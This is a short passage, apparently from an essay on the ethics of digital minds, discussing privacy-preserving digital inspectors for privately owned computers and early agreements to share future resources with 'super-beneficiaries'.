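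Enforcing any of these standards would require looking inside privately owned computers, where a mind could be helpless and hidden from everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors with full access to a machine, who would report any crimes and then forget everything else. The inspectors' source code could be public so anyone could check how they worked. Such inspections would protect privacy much better than ordinary surveillance, but whoever controlled the inspectors would have great power over both the minds and their owners.

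Some of these rules may be easier to agree on early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals have more reason to share power before they know who will have it, because most would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. The same reasoning could lead humans who disagree about super-beneficiaries to accept a split while neither side can be sure of getting its way. Because the super-beneficiaries will have had no say in the split, the negotiators should let them challenge its terms later.
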